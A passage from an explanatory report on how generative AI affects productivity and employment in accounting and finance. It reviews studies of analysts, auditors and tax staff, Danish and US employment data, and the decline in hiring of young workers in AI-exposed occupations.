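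Concentrating on entries with low confidence scores works only if the scores help predict errors. *SenseAI* (2026) collected 1,439 judgements by language models, mostly GPT-5.2, on the tone of financial news, along with the model's stated confidence in each. Human reviewers corrected answers with 70% confidence about as often as those with 60%. An accountant who concentrated on the low scores from such a system would be choosing entries almost at random. Before relying on a threshold, a firm would have to check a sample of its own entries above and below it.

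More experienced accountants also used AI for different tasks. In Choi and Xie's data, accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions but 3% less for accruals, which are costs or income recorded in the month they belong to, before any money has changed hands. For example, recording December's legal costs before the lawyer has sent a bill means estimating the work the lawyer did, which the bank feed doesn't show. Experienced accountants seem to use AI for the work that is easy to check and make the estimates themselves.

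### Why novices gain most in some jobs

Studies of other occupations have often found that beginners benefit most. In a large study of customer support, which Sisodia summarises, an AI assistant raised productivity much more for novices and less skilled staff than for experienced ones, perhaps because it passed on what the best staff did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in the Chinese retailer Alibaba's customer service, found that AI narrowed the gap in customer ratings between weaker and stronger staff but disrupted how some top performers worked. *Generative AI and labour productivity*, from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that programmers using an AI assistant produced over 50% more code than comparable colleagues, but the gain was statistically significant only among junior staff.

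These results can be consistent with Choi and Xie's. In customer support, the assistant often supplies good answers to common problems, which beginners lack, and customers soon complain if an answer doesn't work. When code fails to run, the programmer knows even sooner. But a bookkeeper who records a repair as new equipment may not learn of the mistake until an auditor checks the accounts months later, so the ability to doubt a plausible suggestion matters more in accounting.

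The size of the gain also depends on how well each person does without help. Suppose the software categorises 90 of 100 transactions correctly and flags 20 as doubtful, including 8 of its 10 mistakes. A senior who gets 95 right without it corrects those 8 and ends with 98. A junior who gets 80 right without it accepts every suggestion and ends with 90. The junior gains ten points and the senior three, although the senior made better use of the software. If the junior got 89 right without it, the gain would be only one point.

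Choi and Xie's comparison by experience has the same weakness as their other survey results, since senior accountants may have different clients and more freedom to choose which tasks they give to AI. The comparison is a good reason to watch how juniors review AI's work, but it is weak evidence that AI always favours experience, even within accounting.

### Analysts and central bank staff

Analysts who write research for investors provide some of the best evidence in finance, because their forecasts can be checked against what companies later earned. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. In December 2023, the data provider FactSet added a generative AI tool, Mercury, to its platform at no extra cost to subscribers. The study uses difference-in-differences to compare reports that cited FactSet with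 reports that relied on other data, before and after Mercury's launch.

In the September 2026 version, reports linked to FactSet drew on 26% more distinct sources after the change, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But average forecast accuracy fell relative to that of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered complex sets of companies, had small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day.

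Xue and colleagues tested whether the AI had supplied worse information by training a statistical model to predict earnings from the same signals in the reports, along with company data and recent forecasts. The model's accuracy did not fall where the analysts' did, which suggests that the information was sound and the analysts had too little time to weigh it. An analyst with four companies reporting on one morning now has more charts and more conflicting signals to consider for each, but the same few hours to make four forecasts.

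Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its writer had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so those written before and after the change may come from somewhat different analysts. The study adjusts for fixed differences between analysts, and similar tests on three rival data providers found no such shift, which makes an industry-wide trend a less likely explanation. An earlier version of the paper put the rise in forecast errors at 59%. The current abstract gives no such figure and limits the harm to analysts with heavy demands on their attention, so the earlier figure is best not used.

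Experiments give cleaner comparisons, usually on smaller tasks. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) had three financial analysts answer questions about large banks using the banks' public documents. The researchers randomly assigned each question to either a manual search or an AI tool that retrieves passages and drafts an answer. Analysts using the tool had to accept its first reply. At least two weeks later, they returned to those questions and could ask the tool follow-up questions or open the documents.

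Analysts took 4.0 minutes a question when they searched by hand and 1.2 minutes, or 70% less, when they used AI and were free to check its answers. The 0.3 minutes reported for accepting the AI's first reply cannot be right, since the shortest recorded time was half a minute. The analysts agreed with an earlier research team's vetted answers 53% of the time when they searched by hand and 59% when they accepted the AI's first reply. With about 160 answers in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Botti and colleagues report that accuracy was higher still when analysts could follow up, but by then they were seeing the questions for the second time.

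The analyst who scored highest on subject knowledge saved the least time, going from 1.9 minutes to 1.2, while another went from 5.5 to 1.0. That fits the studies in which experts have less to gain, though three volunteers are too few to establish a pattern.

*A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia that found large improvements in quality and efficiency for most participants. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute the gains on the tested tasks to AI. Those tasks were designed to resemble the staff's jobs, but someone else had already defined them, as with GDPval's work samples. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also warns that trials of this kind often lack realism.

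### Auditors and tax staff

Much of the recent evidence on auditors is opinion and studies of attitudes. Bloomberg Government's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) describes a survey in which half of finance leaders said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit, of their 2024 accounts. Finance leaders can judge whether the auditors asked sensible questions, but they have little way of knowing what the auditors missed.

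Senior auditors may also be slow to use the tools, in which case their better judgement about doubtful suggestions would not help. In experiments described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), highly experienced auditors ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. The researchers think this gap can make them averse to AI, and tested an exercise in which auditors first reflect on what they value or do well. According to Gies Business (2026), the researchers also suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that someone lacks expertise.

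AI may also worsen the work that comes after the task it helps with. *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* proposes two experiments to test whether automating one audit task lowers auditors' motivation and then their judgement on the next, but this prediction still needs data. If it is correct, a trial that times only the automated task will overstate the benefit of AI.

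There is little controlled evidence on how AI affects output in tax work. *Client Suspicion of AI-Assistance in Tax Professional Communications* reports an experiment in which 145 US taxpayers each received an email from a tax professional, either written by a person or refined by AI. Participants did not always correctly identify whether AI had been used. The researchers had predicted that those who suspected AI, rightly or wrongly, would be more likely to look for another preparer. If clients do leave for this reason, a firm could lose more than it gains from writing emails faster.

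### What banks report about their own tools

For bankers and financial advisers, most of the available figures come from their employers. Sisodia collects many of them:

- JPMorganChase had given 200,000 people access to its LLM Suite within eight months of the 2024 release.
- Morgan Stanley's AskResearchGPT answers questions from tens of thousands of the bank's own research reports.
- Bank of America says that more than 90% of its employees use an internal assistant, and that calls to its IT help desk have fallen a great deal.
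- Goldman Sachs introduced its assistant across the firm in 2025.

Sisodia treats these reports as evidence of what the banks have deployed, and separates them from evidence about productivity. An employee with access may use the tool once a month or all day. Fewer help desk calls are a saving, but they are weak evidence that bankers finish merger models sooner. To measure that, a bank could give the tool to randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, then compare the two groups' completed deals, hours worked and errors found in review.

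In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. Only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the broad class of systems that includes language models. A bank could therefore count as an AI user because of a fraud detector it installed long before ChatGPT.

### From time saved to output per worker

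Even a well-measured percentage saving on one task can be larger than the saving on the finished product. The Federal Reserve staff's experiment timed only a first attempt at each question. The team that had done the original work spent significantly longer because it used several rounds of review and discussed some questions as a group. If review took another 6 minutes with or without AI, the total would fall from 10 minutes to 7.2, a saving of 28% instead of 70%.

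Review may also take longer. Suppose a junior takes four hours to draft a memo on a lease and a senior takes one hour to check it. With AI, the junior takes one hour, but the senior takes two because they can no longer assume that the junior has read the whole lease. Total time falls from five hours to three, but if a senior's hour costs three times as much as a junior's, the memo costs the same as before. One accountant in Choi and Xie's survey, quoted in Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*, said that AI reduces routine work but "requires constant review and validation".

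Auditors also have to wait for other people. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) compares how long eleven models and human auditors take to complete audit workpapers. Its estimates for the auditors exclude waiting for clients and outside confirmations, senior review, and any rework that follows. If a bank takes ten days to confirm a balance, an agent that finishes the rest of the work in twenty minutes barely changes when the audit ends. The auditor still saves some hours, which add to output if another client's file is ready.

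The value of a saved hour also depends on the time of year. A tax practice with ten staff might have 500 hours of work a week in March, before the filing deadline, and 300 in July. If AI cuts the time for every task by a tenth, staff have less to do in July, but the firm produces nothing extra unless it can find more summer work. In March, the same saving cuts the average week from 50 hours to 45. The partners could use those hours to take on about 11% more returns or let people go home earlier. If people go home earlier, output per hour rises but output per worker does not.

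Some firms will use the time saved to improve the product, as the analysts with longer and richer reports seem to have done. Clients may value this without paying more, especially when the fee is fixed. Estrada (2026), in *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet*, reports a study in which executives saw productivity gains from AI that had not yet appeared in revenue. Executives may be overestimating the gains. But revenue would also stay the same if a firm's staff finished the same fixed-fee work in less time. The firm would gain financially only if it sold the spare hours or paid staff for fewer hours.

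## Do firms that use AI employ fewer accountants and finance staff?

To see whether employers use the time AI saves to cut staff, researchers compare employers that have adopted AI with those that have not. The two most relevant comparisons for accounting and finance seem to conflict. In the decade to 2023, US companies that looked for AI specialists to work in accounting advertised fewer accounting jobs. But two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots employed people for as many hours as workplaces that did not.

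### Job advertisements at US public companies

Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore and Stephen Glaeser of the University of North Carolina and Jens Böke of the University of Münster examined more than 76 million job postings from about 6,800 public companies, covering 2014 to 2023. They could not observe which software each company used, so they treated postings that combined AI skills with accounting work as a sign of investment. *AI and the accounting profession*, an account of the study by UNC's Kenan-Flagler Business School, reports that each such posting was associated with about five fewer postings that asked for accounting skills and about two fewer for traditional accounting roles, such as auditors and tax specialists. Most advertisements for auditors ask for accounting skills, so adding the two figures would probably count some postings twice.

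The pattern appeared in tax, audit and financial reporting. Companies with more AI in their accounting also filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and the reports were easier to read. Audit costs were roughly $425,000 lower for a typical company, which is about five times the median annual pay of a US accountant. A lower audit bill reduces the audit firm's income, which puts pressure on jobs there too.

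The researchers found no meaningful change in profitability, tax rates or the likelihood of a restatement (a company's correction of its published accounts). Errors in the companies' tax forecasts fell by about 1.1 percentage points. Li, Ma and colleagues, in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting and Management Earnings Forecast*, also identified adopters by their hiring of accountants with AI skills, and found that managers' earnings forecasts became more accurate after adoption. These results make it less likely that companies simply cut accounting staff and accepted worse accounts. However, restatements are rare and can come years after the original error, so mistakes made in 2022 or 2023 may not have come to light in time for the study.

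AI roles made up fewer than 3% of job postings in each area of accounting, and the researchers describe the effect on jobs so far as relatively modest. It would still be noticeable at a company that used AI heavily. If the whole association were causal, a company that posted 1,000 accounting jobs, 10 of them for AI specialists, would have posted about 50 more without the specialists. Gallemore has suggested that a company that used to need 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need two to oversee the process. That is a guess about where the technology could lead, and the cut would be much larger than the study's estimates imply.

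### Why fewer advertisements may not mean fewer accountants

The number of jobs a company advertises depends on how many people leave as well as how many it wants to employ. Suppose a finance department has 100 accountants and 15 leave each year. It has to advertise 15 jobs to stay the same size. If working conditions improve and only 10 leave, it advertises five fewer jobs but still employs 100 accountants. AI could cause this drop in postings if it took over the dull work that had been driving people away.

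Companies may also reword their job advertisements. A company that used to advertise for a "cost accountant" might now advertise for a "finance data analyst" and drop accounting from the required skills, even though the new employee will do much of the same work. Payroll records would show whether the department had shrunk.

Companies that adopt AI also differ from those that don't. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of US public companies and found that adopters tended to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research and on selling and administration. If the early adopters of machine learning were similar, they may have been reorganising their finance departments anyway. For example, a company that merges six regional accounting offices into one needs fewer accountants, and it may hire an automation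 specialist as part of the same plan. Researchers can adjust for a company's size, but a decision to reorganise is much harder to adjust for, and it affects both kinds of hiring.

The study also covers mainly older technology, since ChatGPT was available for only about the last year of its data. De la Parra and her colleagues measured the machine learning, deep learning and natural-language processing that companies were building into their accounting. Companies needed specialists to build those systems, but any accountant can use a chatbot, so advertisements for AI specialists are a poorer guide to AI use now than they were in 2018.

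### Audit firms before ChatGPT

An earlier study of audit firms avoided the problem with job postings by using résumés, which record jobs that people actually held. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (2022), Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues analysed more than 310,000 résumés to measure how much the 36 largest US audit firms had invested in AI staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in this investment was associated with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. It was also associated with a 5% lower chance that a client would later restate its accounts and with 0.9% lower audit fees.

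Because fees hardly fell, clients had little reason to buy more, and the firms could do roughly the same amount of work with fewer people. But the study covered only 36 firms, so a few that were restructuring for other reasons could have influenced the result. The delay also matters for judging later evidence, because a researcher who checked these firms after only a year or two might have concluded that AI had no effect on staffing.

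### Danish workplaces after ChatGPT

The best evidence on language models so far comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants and financial advisers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The second round covered 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They also used these records to follow colleagues who had not answered the survey and people who had since left.

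About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, and about 6% banned it. Bans were more persistent in jobs that involve sensitive data, such as financial advice. Company characteristics such as size, age and productivity explained 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Many similar employers had therefore chosen different policies, which makes it easier to compare those that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't.

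Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Total hours worked changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 2%. Hiring and departures were also similar. People who worked at the encouraging workplaces before the release did not lose hours afterwards, whether they stayed or left. The results were the same where employers also bought a business version of a chatbot and trained staff to use it.

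Neither employment nor pay changed by a statistically significant amount for accountants or for financial advisers, and the same was true of each of the other nine occupations. But the margins of error for single occupations are wide. The 2% limit applies to all 11 occupations together, so a larger fall in accounting jobs alone could have gone undetected.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable non-users who had no encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed in full before ChatGPT. Without the earlier records, a 2024 survey would have made it look as though using AI raised pay substantially. De la Parra's adopters could also have differed from other companies before they adopted AI.

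Many of the exposed occupations in Denmark lost young workers, as in the United States, but the losses were not concentrated where employers encouraged chatbot use. Early-career workers held about 8% of the jobs in these occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out encouragement reducing that share by more than a third of a point at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Because 43% of workplaces did so, adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of the overall decline, or less than a quarter.

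### Where the saved time went

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Among users whose employers had taken some initiative on AI, 17% or 18% had also taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots. More than a third of all the new AI-related work was checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. An accounting department could therefore save two hours on a draft report and keep the same headcount, because it spends one hour reviewing the draft and the other on a variance analysis that nobody used to have time for.

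Still, the difference in AI use between the two groups of workplaces was fairly small. Where employers had taken no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Daily use was 18% where employers encouraged chatbots but offered neither a business version nor training. If those 11 extra daily users per 100 workers each saved one hour of an eight-hour day, and the employer cut staff to match, total hours would fall by 1.4%. That is within the 2% that the study cannot rule out.

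Competition between firms could also hide job losses. If an accounting firm that uses AI wins clients from one that doesn't, the first might keep all its staff while the second dismisses people, and comparing the two would make AI look good for employment. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by following the 11 occupations as a group. The group's share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20% before and after chatbots arrived, so a large hidden loss across the group is unlikely, although accountants are only a small part of it.

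A more serious weakness is that the Danish records stop in December 2024, when most workers were using chatbots to draft text and answer questions. Since then, AI agents have become able to carry out much longer jobs on their own. Like the systems that De la Parra's specialists were hired to build, an agent that matches payments and closes the books can take over a whole process instead of helping someone with part of it. That difference may help explain why the American and Danish results differ. The Danish results are therefore a better guide to what chatbots did in their first two years than to what agents will do.

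### Other studies since ChatGPT

Several other recent studies have found little effect on total employment. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, who found that many firms had adopted generative AI but few saw much effect on employment or revenue per worker. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a US study that linked survey answers about AI use to official records and found small wage gains in occupations that used AI more, with no decline in employment or job openings. The paper also cites research on job postings that found no reduction in hiring where AI adoption was highest.

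These findings count against large job losses, but Meng and Chen (2026) argue in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the findings are weaker evidence than they seem. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their total hours. Each hour of use therefore saved about 20 minutes. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, employment would have fallen by only about 2%, which is difficult to detect.

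Meng and Chen tested this with a US household survey, repeating a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University that had found no clear effect. They calculated that if employers cut jobs by the full amount of time saved, employment would fall by 0.36% for each percentage point of working time spent using AI. The data were consistent with a fall of up to 0.39%, so the comparison could not rule out cuts of that size. In an occupation where people do a tenth of their work with AI, cuts matching the time saved would mean about 3.6% fewer jobs, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 3.9%. In a second comparison, the data were consistent with a fall of up to 0.45% per percentage point, against 0.35% if cuts matched the time saved.

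Their calculation does not show that employers cut these jobs, and the results are also compatible with no job losses. It assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure and that employers in every occupation respond in the same way. Both assumptions could be wrong for accounting, where firms need enough qualified people to review and sign the work. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to treat "no significant effect" as proof that jobs are safe, especially when the estimate covers a single occupation.

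### Employment since 2022

Official job counts cover more employers, but they don't separate those that use AI from those that don't. If a bank replaces 50 analysts with software and another employer hires 50, the total stays the same. Meng and Chen compared employment growth in 686 US occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. Among occupations in the same broad group, those with one standard deviation more AI use grew 0.7% less, but the margin of error easily includes zero. Across all occupations, the gap was 2.7%. But the same occupations had also grown about 1.6% less between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. That earlier gap is also uncertain, but it suggests that part of the later one continues an older trend.

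Levanon reports that in the official figures for 2025, clerical and sales jobs fell sharply while growth accelerated in much of professional and managerial work. Bookkeepers belong to the clerical group and accountants to the professional one. AI exposure scores did not predict this pattern. On one of the two rankings Levanon tested, more exposed occupations tended to grow slightly faster, with a correlation of 0.28. Bookkeeping clerks and accountants are both in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but clerks had been losing work to ordinary software for years.

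### What the official projections allow for

In the ten-year projections set out earlier, bookkeeping jobs decline while jobs for accountants and financial analysts grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for financial managers will grow even faster, by 10%.

In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), Machovec, Rieley and Rolen use case studies from the 2023–33 projections to explain how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts for AI. A poster by the bureau's staff, *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, lists several business and office administration occupations among those they expect to lose jobs because of generative AI. The bureau's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* describes the later projections, in which credit authorisers, checkers and clerks are among the occupations with falling employment.

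The bureau keeps these adjustments separate from its new AI exposure categories. According to TechInformed, it built the categories from three measures of what AI could do and two of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot. It placed 206 occupations in the highest group, but being in that group is a poor guide to projected job growth. Within it, the bureau projects that employment will fall 5% for customer service representatives and grow nearly 4% for web developers.

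The projected growth in accounting jobs could become a decline if employers replaced fewer of the people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects accounting to add 72,800 jobs between 2024 and 2034, an increase of 5%. It also expects about 124,200 openings a year, nearly all because people retire or change occupation. If AI let employers leave one in ten of those openings unfilled, there would be about 124,000 fewer accountants by 2034 than projected, and the occupation would shrink by about 51,000 jobs, or 3%.

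The adjustments would have to be very large to match what some technologists expect. According to the bureau's technical notes, technology has usually changed occupations gradually because employers need time to work out how to use it. This was true of earlier office software, and the lag at the audit firms Fedyk studied fits the same pattern. If AI agents bring faster change, the bureau's annual updates will probably reflect it only after it has begun.

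### Job cuts attributed to AI

Some employers have named AI as a reason for cutting jobs. In February 2025 the Singaporean bank DBS said it expected to reduce its contract and temporary staff by about 4,000 over three years, mainly by letting contracts end, as AI took on more of their work. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system for callers. It reversed the decision in August, after the staff union objected that call volumes were rising, and admitted that it had not assessed its needs properly.

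Neither case involved accountants or financial analysts in particular. When PwC cut about 1,500 US jobs in May 2025, mostly in audit and tax, it blamed unusually low staff turnover. Many accounting firms hire expecting a large share of juniors to leave, so when fewer do, they have too many staff even if demand has not changed. Because the cuts came during the AI boom, an outsider who didn't know PwC's explanation could easily have attributed the cuts to AI.

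Frank and colleagues call it "AI washing" when firms blame AI for layoffs or hiring freezes that have ordinary financial causes, such as poor results, cost-cutting or overhiring during the pandemic. Blaming AI lets a chief executive sound forward-looking instead of admitting to having hired too many people. The timing of job losses gives the charge some support, because unemployment risk in US business and financial occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

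To test a claim that AI caused job cuts, an investigator would need to know which teams had the software before the cuts. Suppose a bank reduces its loan-processing staff by 12% in offices that use an AI system and by 10% in offices that don't. The comparison suggests that AI explains about 2 percentage points of the reduction, even if the chief executive credits it with the whole amount. The investigator would also need to check whether the remaining staff handled as many loans as before and whether the bank moved some of the work to another country.

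AI may also reduce employment before it can do the work. An employer that expects to need fewer analysts in 2028 might stop replacing those who leave in 2026. AI would have caused that cut, but comparisons based on current AI use would miss it. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible reason why jobs for young workers fell without the fall being linked to AI adoption. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this idea, in which researchers showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI could do in white-collar jobs. The employers raised their estimates of how much work could be automated but did not change their hiring plans. They also expected higher productivity, new kinds of jobs and more spending on training.

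## Jobs for beginners

People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a large sample of US payroll records in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If employers cut those jobs by a fifth and kept all others, total employment in the sample would fall by about 1.5%. Studies of whole workforces could easily miss a loss of that size, so the fourth premise, that the cut falls on beginners, needs evidence on young workers.

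### Why employers may cut junior jobs first

Junior accountants and analysts do much of the work that follows written rules. A first-year auditor might compare 40 invoices with the ledger using a procedure in the firm's manual, and a senior can tell from the file whether the work is right. A language model has learned many of the same rules, and the senior can check its work the same way. Judging whether a client's explanation is believable takes tacit knowledge, which is harder to learn from a manual. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may therefore replace graduates' codified knowledge and make experienced staff more valuable.

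*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) explains why an employer could want fewer juniors even if AI helps them most, as it did in some experiments. AI takes over some junior tasks entirely and makes juniors faster at the rest. If a firm needs tasks done in fairly fixed proportions, both changes reduce the number of juniors it needs. For example, an audit requires a limited number of bank confirmations, however quickly one person can prepare them. But juniors with better tools may take over some of the seniors' work, such as drafting the memo on a difficult lease, which would raise demand for juniors.

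Because firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave, a modest reduction in junior staff can mean a large cut in recruitment. Suppose an audit firm has 1,000 staff, including 300 juniors, and a third of the juniors move up or leave each year. It recruits 100 graduates a year to replace them. If the firm decides that 270 juniors are enough, it recruits 70 the next year. Total staff falls by 3% and junior staff by 10%, but the graduate intake falls by 30%. The year after, 90 juniors move up or leave and the firm recruits 90. Most of the drop in recruitment was temporary, so a single year's intake is a poor guide to how many juniors a firm will want in future.

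### Young workers in US payroll records

The latest evidence on young workers comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company. In their August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed full-time workers at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Their sample included between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They sorted occupations into quintiles by exposure to AI and measured how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

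| Workers in the sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed quintile | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed quintiles | about +10% |

The number of jobs held by young workers fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people therefore held 19% fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than they would have if those jobs had grown as fast as the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this shortfall as their headline figure, but almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the exposed ones.

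Some of that growth may have nothing to do with AI. Employment of young home health aides has risen, for example, but an ageing population would probably have needed more of them even without language models. If the less exposed occupations had grown by 5% instead of 10%, the shortfall would be about 15%, even though nothing would be different for young accountants.

The shortfall widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Using a further month of ADP data, Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that young people held 3% fewer jobs in highly exposed occupations in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row. Richardson had reported a 4.3% annual fall for June, but one better month is not enough to show that the decline is slowing.

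The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the whole shortfall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that in a February 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using their broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier losses. In the August paper, the gap mostly remained after adjustments for interest rates and remote work, but it roughly halved after an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation.

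The results give a student little reason to prefer finance to accounting. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile, which includes accountants and bookkeeping clerks, than in the least exposed. It grew about 15 points less in the second most exposed quintile, which includes financial analysts and personal financial advisers. Given the margins of error, the two figures could easily be the same.

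### Hiring and departures

The number of young people in an occupation can fall because employers hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured both. They divided the number of workers who joined a firm over a year, and separately the number who left, by the number employed at the start. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in the leaving rate was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, so dismissals do not explain the gap in employment between the two groups. The gap comes from hiring, which fell further in the most exposed occupations.

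Evidence from Europe is similar. ProMarket reports that Swedish employers highly exposed to AI hired far fewer 22- to 25-year-olds, while departures changed only about a quarter as much. Swedish employers generally have to dismiss their newest staff first, which limits whom they can let go, so it is easier to shrink by hiring less. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

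Slower hiring affects graduates looking for a first job much more than those who already have one. Someone who joined an audit firm in 2022 may not have noticed any change, while a person with the same degree and grades who applied in 2025 faced more competition for each place.

A firm also has fewer junior jobs to fill when fewer juniors leave, as at PwC before its 2025 job cuts. A general slowdown in hiring may also hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others. Many of them require a degree, so people enter them later and more of the 22- to 25-year-olds are looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at occupations that do not require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar gap in both.

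### Automation and complementary use

If AI is causing the fall in hiring, junior jobs should be disappearing mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They compared occupations by the share of use that was automation, the share that was complementary and the total amount of use, with all three in the same calculation.

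Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for those aged 26 to 30, and small and not statistically significant for older workers. Complementary use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49. More recent data on Claude gave similar results for automation.

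Young workers have been hurt mainly in occupations where people use Claude for automation. This is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would produce the same pattern. It is also a bad sign for accountants, who are in the group with the most automation. Their automation score is less certain than most, though, because Anthropic's records also include people doing their own tax returns.

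The researchers also found that employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, and fell least in the states that use it least. But states with heavy AI use may differ in other ways. A state with many technology companies, for example, would probably have had both heavy use of Claude and a sharp slowdown in hiring after the pandemic boom.

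Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the idea about codified and tacit knowledge. They scored each occupation on how much it relies on formal education (codified knowledge) and on experience and training at work (tacit knowledge). Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. When they controlled for the share of workers with a degree, the second relationship remained but the first was no longer significant, so the first may reflect a poor market for graduates in general.

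### How well the figures describe accounting and finance

Neither the paper nor the lab's dashboard charts young accountants or financial analysts separately. The dashboard, last updated on October 21, 2026, follows four occupations: software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. Young software developers and customer service representatives have lost many jobs, and both occupations are in the same exposure quintile as accountants. Young accountants could have done much better than the quintile's average without raising it much.

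The ADP sample also differs from the national workforce. It overrepresents large firms and includes very few with under ten employees, so it misses most small accounting practices. It also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. Employment at the sampled firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate. A junior who would once have joined a large company may now work for a new one that the sample does not cover.

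Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The table shows how much more, or less, young people's employment grew in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. A figure of −0.10 would mean it grew 10 percentage points less. The overall comparison covers 2022 to 2024, the latest year available in the survey.

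| Sector | ADP payroll records | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −0.132 | −0.022 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −0.231 | −0.213 |
| Education, health and public administration | −0.074 | +0.245 |

Across the whole economy, the gap in the census survey is a sixth the size of the gap in ADP's payroll records, and it could be zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey may explain some of the difference. Without the weights, the survey's gap rises to 0.047, still much smaller than ADP's.

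The two sources agree closely in the sector that contains most accounting firms and banks. The survey's range of estimates is wide, from −0.353 to −0.072, but it is entirely below zero, so young people clearly lost ground in that sector's more exposed jobs. But the sector also includes software companies, law firms and consultancies, and the loss of junior programming jobs could account for much of the gap. Bookkeepers at factories and accountants at hospitals work in other sectors, where the payroll figures may be a poor guide.

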